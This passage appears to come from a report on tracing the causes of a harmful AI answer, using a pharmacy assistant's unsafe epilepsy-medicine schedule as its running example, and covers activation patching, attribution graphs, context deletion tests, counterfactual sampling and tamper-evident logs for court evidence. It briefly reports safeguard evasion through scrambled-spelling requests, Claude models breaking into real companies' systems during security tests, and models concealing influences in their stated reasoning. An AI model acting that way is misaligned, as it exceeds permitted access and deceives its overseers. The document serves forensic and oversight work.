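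Backup of this kind seems to be common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway led from his name to "basketball", and another promoted sports in general because the question contained the word "sport". Mechanisms can also compete. In a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards, some components promoted complying and others promoted refusing. Patching a component that promotes refusal would make the bad answer more likely, so its share would be negative.

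Patching can also help show whether the leaflet and the model's training were duplicate causes of "ten days" or the leaflet pre-empted the training. If the components that carry the trained schedule were already pushing towards "days" in the original run, the causes were duplicates. If those components became active only after the expert removed the leaflet's signal, the leaflet pre-empted the training.

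### A study of harmful answers

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied mediation analysis to six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request from a standard collection with a harmless one that differed by a few words. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on making a book. They then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, first for whole layers, then for attention blocks and MLPs, and finally for small groups of neurons.

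They measured the indirect effect of a component M by comparing the probabilities of every possible next token:

IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched(M) − P_harmless|

The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the model's vocabulary. The effect is positive if the patch moves the probabilities closer to those of the harmless run.

MLPs in the late layers had the largest positive effects, about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, and the final layer had a negative effect in every model. The words in the last quarter of the prompt mattered most. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs produce both the harmful content and a signal about it, and that a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate.

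The evidence for this account is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The formula measures how different the two runs are, not how harmful the answer is. If a model refuses the bomb request and writes the book tutorial, a component that helps it refuse will also have a positive effect, because patching that component makes the two runs more alike. In the researchers' closer study of the bomb and book prompts, the patch with the largest effect changed the most probable next token from "calor" to "shelter". Neither looks like the start of a refusal or bomb instructions.

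The results for whole layers are also puzzling. In an ordinary transformer, each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so replacing all of one layer's output should reproduce the harmless run exactly, whichever layer the investigator chooses. The effects were instead near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last, which suggests that the procedure replaced only part of the output or that the positions in the two prompts did not match.

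The experiment did not find the gating neurons either. No small group of neurons had a statistically significant effect, which fits a mechanism spread over many neurons at least as well as one concentrated in a few. The researchers also grouped neurons by their position in the layer, assuming that neighbours do related work.

Even a sound finding about one model may not hold for another. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan et al., 2026) compared successful and failed answers from Qwen and Llama models. In the failures, attention blocks and MLPs matched less closely in the information supporting the answer, and the balance shifted from checking an answer towards committing to one. But the detailed internal patterns varied with architecture. An expert should therefore test the pharmacy's own assistant rather than rely on published results for a different model.

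### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a component matters but not what its activation represents. One neuron often responds to many unrelated things. To get units that people can interpret, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the outputs of the original model's MLPs. Its units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or the capital of a state, and only a small fraction are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

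For a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. The connections between features then become simple enough to calculate:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

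The result is an attribution graph, a map of the paths from the words of the prompt through the features to one token of the output. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by only about a fifth.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Their graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the path through Texas, because they had predicted the specific new answer rather than only that the answer would change.

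The 2025 papers report these measures of how much the method captures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often an 18-layer model gave the same next token with the transcoder in place of its MLPs | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness of a representative graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement score of the same graph | 0.61 |
| Correlation between one feature's predicted influence on another and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
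| Prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |

Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt words instead of error nodes, weighted toward the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths from the prompt to the output that don't pass through an error node.

Error nodes sometimes completely hide what caused an output. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask the model for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. People trying to evade a safeguard tend to write unusual prompts like this one, so the method may be weakest in those cases.

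Because attention is frozen, the graph also cannot show why information moved from one word to another, only that it did. In the epilepsy case, it might show that "ten" came from the leaflet without explaining why the model relied on a leaflet about a different medicine. A later paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reports that this omission made graphs useless for many prompts and adds a way to trace attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs with interpretable attention for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

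Some work in 2026 suggests that experts may not always need a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, with a better way of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Roughly, those neurons nearly reproduced the behaviour by themselves, and removing them nearly abolished it. The researchers checked this on the original model, so an opposing lawyer could not object that they had studied only an imitation. But in a 30-prompt test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than plain neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, and another did not.

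A graph normally explains a single token, but a dangerous conversation may develop over many messages. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes features that summarise a whole turn. In 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, completeness and replacement scores rose with conversation length. Explaining a single token may be enough for the woman's schedule, since so much depended on "days" instead of "weeks".

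### Where to look and where to intervene

Researchers who have found where a model stores something do not necessarily know where to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used patching to measure how much information each layer's MLP carried. They then used ROME, which rewrites the parameters of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer.

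The patching results barely helped predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the patching effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the patching results to predict. But the researchers found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, patching results helped predict success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

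These findings do not refute patching, because patching identifies where information passed during one answer, whereas an edit changes how the model will calculate many future answers. An edit can therefore work far from the place that patching identifies. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the right place. The results for GPT-J give reason to doubt that it does, because an edit that works at nearly every layer is weak evidence of which layer held the fact.

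Ganguli and Moraffah tried to defend models against harmful requests by steering the activations in the three layers with the largest effects towards those of harmless prompts. This improved the models' defence by only about 4%. An expert who says that a component caused the ten-day schedule should therefore not assume that changing that component was the best way to prevent it.

### Evidence about internals in a lawsuit

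Finding the component that contributed to a bad answer does not identify which firm is responsible, because the developer set the component's parameters in pre-training and the fine-tuning firm then changed them. An expert could better separate the two firms' contributions by putting the same question many times to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Patching could then help explain any difference.

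The 70% share in the worked example does not show whether the but-for test is met either. Patching lowered the probability of a bad answer from 0.62 to 0.20, so the formula for the probability of necessity gives 0.42/0.62, or about 0.68. But this compares the real answer with one produced after somebody copied an activation from a different prompt into the middle of the calculation, which no firm had a duty to do. The court needs to know what would have happened if a firm had trained, tested or instructed the model carefully, and it can often find out without examining the model's internals.

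Evidence about the model's internals could still help show that the assistant was defective. Suppose features representing the danger of stopping epilepsy medicine became active whenever anyone asked the woman's question, but fine-tuning had weakened their connection to the features that lead to a refusal. This would suggest a lasting fault rather than a single chance output, and would give the expert a reason to examine the fine-tuning firm's training examples.

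Such evidence could also show that a firm knew about a tendency before anyone was hurt. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The company attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning about evidence that the systems were real, and noted that it had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. If a pharmacy assistant's developer had recorded a similar warning about medical advice, the developer would struggle to argue that the woman's injury was unforeseeable.

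A claimant may also want to show that a safer design was feasible. Hase and colleagues' three measures of a successful edit are a good checklist for showing this. The change should correct the answer to the original question, work when someone rewords the question, and leave correct answers to similar questions unchanged. In the epilepsy case, a fix that stopped the ten-day schedule but also made the assistant refuse to explain how to take the tablets would be a poor alternative. The claimant does not need to find the faulty component first. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, even though it could not identify a single root cause.

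Courts should be cautious about how much weight they give these methods. Anthropic used two tools to read the models' activations in its investigation. One, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), turns activations into written explanations, which can include things the model never represented. Anthropic treated agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, but said the results only weakly suggested that one model's statements did not match its internal state. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more. Those have limits too, since Anthropic had earlier concluded from the written reasoning that the models believed their targets were simulated, and later decided it had overstated this.

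In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to understand models completely to practical safety work, including forensic investigation of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Tools for explaining a single incident may therefore improve before anyone can fully explain how a model works.

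A developer should not be able to defend itself just by producing a graph that shows no defect. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing is only modest evidence that a model is safe. The graphs are also informative for only about a quarter of prompts, so an expert could present only those that favor her side. Experts for both sides should disclose every prompt they tried, and should label the features before testing them, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

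The woman's expert can run these tests herself only if the model's parameters are public. Anthropic released a library that works on such models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). If the parameters are secret, the expert would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

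## Tracing an output to the prompt, the context and chance

An expert can test what the context contributed without the training data or the parameters. She can ask the assistant the woman's question repeatedly with one part of the context changed, and count how often it gives the ten-day schedule. This is the easiest step in the causal path to test by experiment, provided the pharmacy kept the context and can still run the same version of the model.

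### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes one part of the context, reruns the model with the rest unchanged and compares the answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of rerun as the reference standard for whether a piece of information influenced an answer.

Suppose the context contained the pharmacy's standing instructions, the leaflet about a different medicine, an earlier message in which the woman mentioned a holiday in two weeks, and her last message asking how to stop. An expert runs each version 1,000 times and gets these invented results:

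| Change to the context | Unsafe schedules per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Add the missing instruction | 40 |
| Remove the leaflet | 60 |
| Remove the message about the holiday | 100 |
| Reword the last message without changing its meaning | 290 |

Two batches of answers from an identical context would often differ by about 20, so the drop from 300 to 290 is not evidence of an effect. The other drops are far too large to be due to chance. The probability of necessity is 0.87 for the missing instruction (as before), 0.80 for the leaflet and 0.67 for the holiday message, so each was probably a but-for cause of the schedule.

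Each part of the context needs a slightly different test. The claim against the pharmacy is about an omission, so the expert has to add the missing instruction, in words that a careful pharmacy would have used. She has to reword the last message instead of deleting it, because otherwise the assistant would have no question to answer. Earlier turns are harder to remove because the assistant's replies may repeat what the woman wrote. If the expert removes the holiday message but leaves a reply that wishes the woman a pleasant trip, the context still contains the information. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that an investigator can easily remove a user's suggestion without changing the task, but can't easily do the same with the standing instructions, the conversation history or a tool result that the model used partway through a job.

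### A score for every sentence

A real context may contain hundreds of sentences, and testing them one at a time is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Split the context into sentences and delete a random selection of them.
2. Compute how probable the original answer would be with the sentences that are left.
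3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts the answer's probability from the sentences present.

If *vᵢ* is 1 when sentence *i* is present and 0 when it is not, the equation is:

log-odds of the original answer ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *w_d v_d*

The weight *wᵢ* is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

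Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how much less probable the answer became. ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, including ranking sentences by their similarity to the answer. Ranking by the model's attention weights worked nearly as well on one model but badly on another. When they planted a malicious instruction in a document, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

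These scores measure what led to the answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution. This may differ from what supports the answer, which they call corroborative attribution. A search for support would probably miss the leaflet, since it contains nothing about epilepsy medicine, but a deletion test would find it because removing the leaflet changes the schedule.

ContextCite needs the probability of the answer, which a chat window doesn't show, so an outside expert may have to count answers instead, as in the table. Counting also lets her include every unsafe schedule, whereas ContextCite tracks the probability of one exact answer.

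### Parts that work together

Like the effects of a model's components, the effects in the table cannot simply be added together. Removing the leaflet lowers the rate of unsafe schedules by 24 percentage points and removing the holiday message lowers it by 20, which makes 44 in total, but the original rate was only 30%. The effects overlap because the leaflet offered a short schedule and the holiday gave a reason to choose one.

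Suppose the rate of unsafe schedules is 2% with both the leaflet and the holiday message removed. A method that added up percentages would predict a rate below zero. ContextCite's log-odds give a closer prediction of 1.6%, because removing the leaflet multiplies the odds of an unsafe schedule by about 0.15 and removing the holiday message multiplies them by about 0.26. Whether two causes seem to interact can therefore depend on the scale the expert uses.

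Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the parts. Imagine adding the parts to the context one at a time and recording how much each raises the rate of bad answers. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. If v(*S*) is the rate when only the parts in *S* are present, and there are *n* parts, the value for part *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(*S* with *i*) − v(*S*) ]

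The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The leaflet and the holiday message can be added in only two orders. The rate is 2% with neither, 10% with the leaflet alone, 6% with the message alone and 30% with both. The leaflet adds 8 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 16. The message adds 4 or 20, so its value is 12. The two values sum to 28, the difference between 30% and 2%.

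Shapley values are attractive for dividing blame because they add up to the total effect, but they don't measure but-for causation. The leaflet's value of 16 is an average that includes its effect in a hypothetical conversation where the woman never mentioned her holiday. A court applying the but-for test would compare the actual context with the same context without the leaflet, which gives a difference of 24 points.

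Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. *TokenShapley* (2025) gets exact values by using a simpler nearest-neighbour model for the attribution, so its scores describe the language model only as well as the nearest-neighbour model approximates it.

Other researchers look for the interactions themselves. *SPEX* (2025) searches for groups of words or sentences that matter jointly, but it needs around 20,000 runs for 100 parts and groups of up to five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, and they fitted decision trees that exploit this pattern. They predicted a model's output after deletions roughly 15 to 25% more accurately than a method that gives each part a single score. They also report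 that Shapley-based scores predicted such outputs worse than a constant guess. An expert in a court case can often avoid the search, because the parties will already have a short list of suspected causes and she can test every combination of them.

### Parts that duplicate each other

Deletion tests can miss a cause when the same information appears twice. Suppose the pharmacy's collection held two leaflets with the same short schedule and, as with the merging fires, either was enough by itself to keep the rate at 30%. Removing one leaflet would not change the rate, but removing both would lower it to 6%. Shapley values handle this case better because they split the 24-point difference equally, giving each leaflet 12 points.

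Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that such copies are common. In about a fifth of the questions they checked from one collection of long documents, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere other than the place marked as its source. They then covered the marked place in questions that four models had answered correctly. Between 76 and 94% of the answers were still correct, but only 20 to 53% were correct when every known copy was covered. Covering only the marked place would have suggested that many of these answers didn't depend on the document.

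ContextCite split the credit among copies in the same experiment. A passage with a copy elsewhere got about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together got about as much as a single passage normally does. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of change in scores as a fault in the explanation, since the model's output stays the same. The change does little harm in a lawsuit if the expert groups the copies before scoring them.

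Yuan and colleagues point out that covering up text can't show which copy the model used. If the two leaflets came from different publishers, the expert could prove that the answer depended on what both leaflets said, but not which publisher's leaflet the model used.

### The leaflet or the training

If deleting the leaflet has little effect, the leaflet may have been irrelevant, or it may have repeated a schedule the model had already learned in training.

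Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores can be used to distinguish these. They fine-tuned three models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them a mix of passages from those documents and from documents left out of the fine-tuning. For three of the four attribution methods, including ContextCite, scores fell after fine-tuning. The researchers then adapted the methods to label each passage as new or already learned. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

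Changing the leaflet reveals more than deleting it. If the expert changes "ten days" to "twelve days" and the assistant starts to recommend twelve, the number came from the leaflet. If it still recommends ten, the number came from somewhere else. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Cited but Unused*. They took answers containing a date or similar value that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced the value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers kept the original value, so the models had supplied it from their parameters.

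The size of the change affects whether a model follows the passage. One model ignored the passage 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The largest model's answers often gave the false value but warned that the source looked wrong. An expert should therefore make a small, plausible change, because replacing ten days with ten years would mostly test whether the model detects implausible values.

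Abbas and colleagues also show that a citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from. The four models that regularly cited their sources attached a citation to 89 to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to answers that came from the passages. Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. If the assistant had printed the leaflet's name under the ten-day schedule, that would help show the leaflet was in the context, but the expert would still have to test whether it made a difference to the answer.

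### What the random draw would have done

All these experiments measure rates, but the woman received one answer, from one series of random draws. The but-for test depends on what she would have received on that occasion.

Suppose that when the model picked "days" over "weeks", "days" had a probability of 0.6, and that it would have had 0.2 if the prompt had included the missing instruction. A fresh draw with the changed prompt would then give "weeks" with probability 0.8.

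A fresh draw changes two things at once, though: the prompt and the luck. To change only the prompt, we have to keep the luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do so with the Gumbel-max method. Each possible next token *t* gets a random number *U(t)* from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and the software picks the token with the highest total:

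chosen token = the *t* with the largest value of log *p(t)* + *U(t)*

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The random numbers are separate from the model's probabilities, so we can change the prompt, recompute *p(t)* and reuse the same *U(t)*.

With only two words, the method amounts to drawing one number *V* between 0 and 1 and choosing "days" if *V* is smaller than the probability of "days". Since the model picked "days", *V* must have been below 0.6. With the changed prompt it would pick "days" again only if *V* was below 0.2. One third of the numbers below 0.6 are also below 0.2, so:

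P(changed prompt averts "days" | model picked "days") = 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 2/3

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of calculation always raises the probability of the word that actually appeared. Here the probability of "days" rises from 0.2 to one third, because having drawn "days" once is evidence that chance favoured it.

Running the assistant a million times would not show whether 2/3 or 0.8 is right, because both assumptions fit the same rates, as do others. For example, a sampler could pick "days" when *V* is below 0.6 under the original prompt and when *V* is above 0.8 under the changed one. It would also produce "days" 60% and 20% of the time, but the changed prompt would avert every bad draw.

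| Assumption about the draw | Probability that the changed prompt averts "days" |
|---|---|
| Same noise, Gumbel-max method | 0.67 |
| Fresh draw | 0.80 |
| Same number, read from the opposite end | 1.00 |

Gumbel-max gives the same value as the simple formula for the probability of necessity, and in a two-word case this is the lowest value that fits the rates. All three values favour the claimant here. But if "days" would still have had a probability of 0.35 with the instruction, the fixed-noise figure would be 0.42 and the fresh-draw figure 0.65, and the outcome could depend on which one the judge accepted. Fixed noise seems closer to the but-for test, which changes only the careless conduct. An expert who prefers the higher figure should at least have to explain why the instruction would also have changed the random noise.

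### Replaying the actual draw

Samplers get their random numbers from a generator, and a firm whose software saved the generator's state can reproduce the numbers behind an output. Chatzi and colleagues saved the state at each step for this purpose. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer, when nobody saved the state, which random numbers could have produced the observed text. This is Pearl's abduction step, and it gives a range of possible numbers rather than the actual ones.

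Even an exact replay can mislead, because the result depends on how the software turns a random number into a word. Suppose it gives each word a range between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose range contains the number. Under the original prompt, "months" covers 0 to 0.5, "days" covers 0.5 to 0.6 and "weeks" covers 0.6 to 1. The number is 0.55, so the software picks "days", the bad answer. Under the changed prompt, "months" covers 0 to 0.3, "days" covers 0.3 to 0.5 and "weeks" covers 0.5 to 1, so the same number gives "weeks". The replay makes it look as if the change prevented the bad answer, although it doubled the probability of "days" from 0.1 to 0.2.

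The Gumbel-max method rules this out because it keeps the original word unless another word has become more likely relative to it. This property is called counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether it is always appropriate, and a firm's real sampler may not have it. An expert who replays a draw should therefore report the rates too.

Long answers are also harder to trace because a trivial change can alter text that comes much later. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and let the model continue with the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical, but later ones differed, and the sad ending became a happy one. A trivial change to the woman's context could likewise have turned "days" into "weeks" by accident. That is a good reason to include harmless changes in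 the experiment, like the reworded last message in the table, to see how much they alone alter the answers.

These difficulties would not arise if the pharmacy had set the assistant to always choose the most probable word. The answer would then contain "days" every time if the probability of "days" were 0.6, and "weeks" every time if the probability of "days" were 0.2, so one rerun would be enough.

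### Asking the model

A lawyer might ask the assistant why it recommended ten days. The assistant would generate its reply from a new context that includes the lawyer's question, and the reply could be wrong even if it reads well. Zhou and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the model had to end its original answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer relied on. They counted information as influential if the model gave the answer that the information pointed to, but gave that answer in at most one of four tries without the information.

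In one experiment, researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model science questions, each with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Before fine-tuning, the model credited the passage 98% of the time when it had influenced the answer and 65% of the time when it had not. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with the last line corrected to match the results of reruns. Three models trained this way credited influential passages 86 to 92% of the time and passages without influence 21 to 38% of the time.

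If a judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the passage mattered or didn't, these rates imply that a statement from the untrained model crediting the passage should raise the probability that it mattered to only 60%. The same statement from a trained model should raise it to between 69 and 81%. An omission by the untrained model is much stronger evidence, because that model left out an influential passage just 2% of the time and an irrelevant one 35% of the time. Its failure to mention the passage should therefore lower the probability to about 5%.

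That doesn't hold for other kinds of information. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven leading commercial models acknowledged its influence in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For most of these models, a statement that the answer didn't rely on anything the user said is nearly worthless as evidence.

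The results were worst for notes in the standing instructions, which are the part the pharmacy wrote. One note stated a wrong answer to the user's question. The trained model followed it almost every time but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it had affected the answer. The epilepsy case is harder still, because the pharmacy's mistake was to leave an instruction out, and an assistant can't report on an instruction it never received.

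Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show what caused the answer. Researchers often check by adding a hint to the question and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models revealed their use of such hints in only 1 to 20% of cases, while a study of 12 open models put their faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did. These figures vary too widely to support a general rule about whether written reasoning is reliable, so an expert would have to test the particular model.

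A model's reasoning can also mention an influence that its final answer omits. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion was shaping the answer. After training, its reasoning acknowledged influence from 80% of the suggestions that were influential and reported influence from 32% of those that weren't. Its final answers acknowledged none of the influential suggestions. If the pharmacy's assistant produced hidden reasoning, the woman's lawyers should ask for it, since it may mention influences that were missing from the answer she saw.

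*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A multi-step dose calculation might depend on the written steps, whereas a model could probably produce "ten days" without any.

An expert can test this by altering the reasoning, like any other part of the context. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether they carry through to what follows. Suppose the assistant's reasoning said that the leaflet recommended ten days. The expert could change "ten days" to "ten weeks" in that line and let the model finish. If the answer still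 said ten days, that line probably did not determine the schedule.

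## The records needed to reconstruct one event

An expert can alter a line of the assistant's hidden reasoning only if somebody saved that reasoning. Every other experiment on a past answer also depends on records, and several firms hold them.

### What has to survive

| Record | What an expert can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Run any test on the model that gave the answer | She tests a different model, which may be safer or more dangerous |
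| Standing instructions | Add the missing instruction and compare | She cannot show that it was missing |
| Full conversation, with any notes the assistant kept from earlier chats | Remove or reword one message | She may overlook a message that prompted the bad answer |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood that day | Remove or alter the leaflet | She may blame the model for the leaflet's effect, or miss the danger altogether |
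| Sampling settings and random seed | Replay the actual draw | Without the seed she can only estimate rates, and without the settings those may be wrong too |
| Filter decisions | See whether a filter checked the answer and let it through | She cannot tell a faulty filter from an absent one |
| Tool calls and their results | Rerun the event with the original results | The tools return today's information, or repeat a real action such as placing an order |
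| Searchable index of the training data | Find the forum posts and retrain without them | She cannot establish that the model ever learned from them |

A gap in the records can mislead an expert without her noticing. In the invented deletion tests, the assistant gave an unsafe schedule in 300 of 1,000 answers with the full context and in 60 of 1,000 without the leaflet. If the pharmacy has since removed the leaflet from its collection and kept no copy, an expert who repeats the woman's question 1,000 times will count about 60 unsafe answers and may conclude that the assistant is fairly safe.

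Developers retire old models, so someone has to keep a model's parameters as well as its version number. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the cost of storage is not a good reason to lose them. Even so, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that firms routinely run language model services without a traceable record of how a given output was produced.

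### Why a replay can differ

Even a complete set of records may not reproduce the original answer, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which it would round up to 101.

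Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token. A server usually processes many customers' questions in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add the numbers. The probabilities behind the woman's answer could therefore have depended very slightly on how many other people were using the service.

Such a small change normally makes no difference. But suppose the software picks "days" when its random number is below the probability of "days", and the number is 0.60000. If that probability shifts from 0.60001 to 0.59999, the software picks "weeks" instead, and the rest of the schedule changes too. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of flipping like this, a 300-token answer would come out differently about 3% of the time. Always choosing the most probable word does not entirely solve the problem, since two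 words can be almost equally probable. Engineers can force the chips to add in a fixed order, but this is usually slower.

An expert should first replay the event many times with nothing changed. If 97 of 100 replays produce the ten-day schedule, she has a sound basis for testing the effect of adding the instruction. If only 30 do, she is probably missing the original random draw or some of the context, and should report rates instead of claiming to have replayed the event.

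### HANSARD

A claimant often has to rely on records made by the firm she is suing. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD, their system for services that use several AI agents, on the assumption that an agent or a firm may try to distort the record.

Before the service starts, the deployer signs and publishes a readiness profile, which lists the channels it will record, the known channels it will not record, and how long it will keep the records. If a record is later unavailable, a court can tell whether the deployer lost it or never committed to making it.

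Separate programs called witnesses, which the agents cannot control, record each time an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends another agent a message, writes to memory or delegates a task. HANSARD labels each piece of information with its source as it enters a context. In the epilepsy case, the leaflet would have a different label from the pharmacy's instructions and the woman's messages, so an expert could remove the leaflet and leave the rest intact. HANSARD also stores agents' explanations of their own behaviour, but does not treat them as evidence of what caused it.

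Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes "ten days" to "ten weeks" in entry 41, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The witnesses continuously publish fingerprints of the log, so a firm cannot secretly recompute the whole chain.

This proves the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, but not its completeness. A log can be intact even if the pharmacy's software never recorded the leaflet. HANSARD therefore numbers the entries in each channel, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. Numbering cannot reveal information that reached the model through a channel without a witness.

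Investigators who replay the events without a suspected cause accept it only if the harm disappears often enough. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate, a range that allows for chance variation between replays, must be above a stated threshold. A civil court might want a threshold of one half. If the harm disappeared in 55 of 100 replays, the interval would run from about 45% to 65%, so its lower end would be below the threshold. The same rate over 1,000 replays would meet the threshold, because the interval would narrow to between 52% and 58%.

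Agents that can replace one another complicate this. Suppose the pharmacy used two drafting agents, and either would have written the ten-day schedule if the other had not. Suppressing one agent averts the harm in 5% of replays, and suppressing both averts it in 95%. Somebody could arrange agents like this on purpose so that no single agent is a but-for cause, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. To detect it they calculate a synergy residual:

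ρ = [v(all agents) − the sum of v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents)

Here *v* is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators suppress the agents in brackets. For the two drafting agents, ρ is (0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.89. A value near 1 means the agents caused the harm together, although neither was decisive alone. If the harm had needed both agents, suppressing either would have averted it in 95% of replays, and ρ would be −1. A high value does not prove bad intent, because engineers also duplicate agents to keep a service running when one fails.

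HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story drawn from the record | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is intact and complete | A description of the recorded events |
| E2 | The same, plus replays with a stated margin of error | That something caused the harm |
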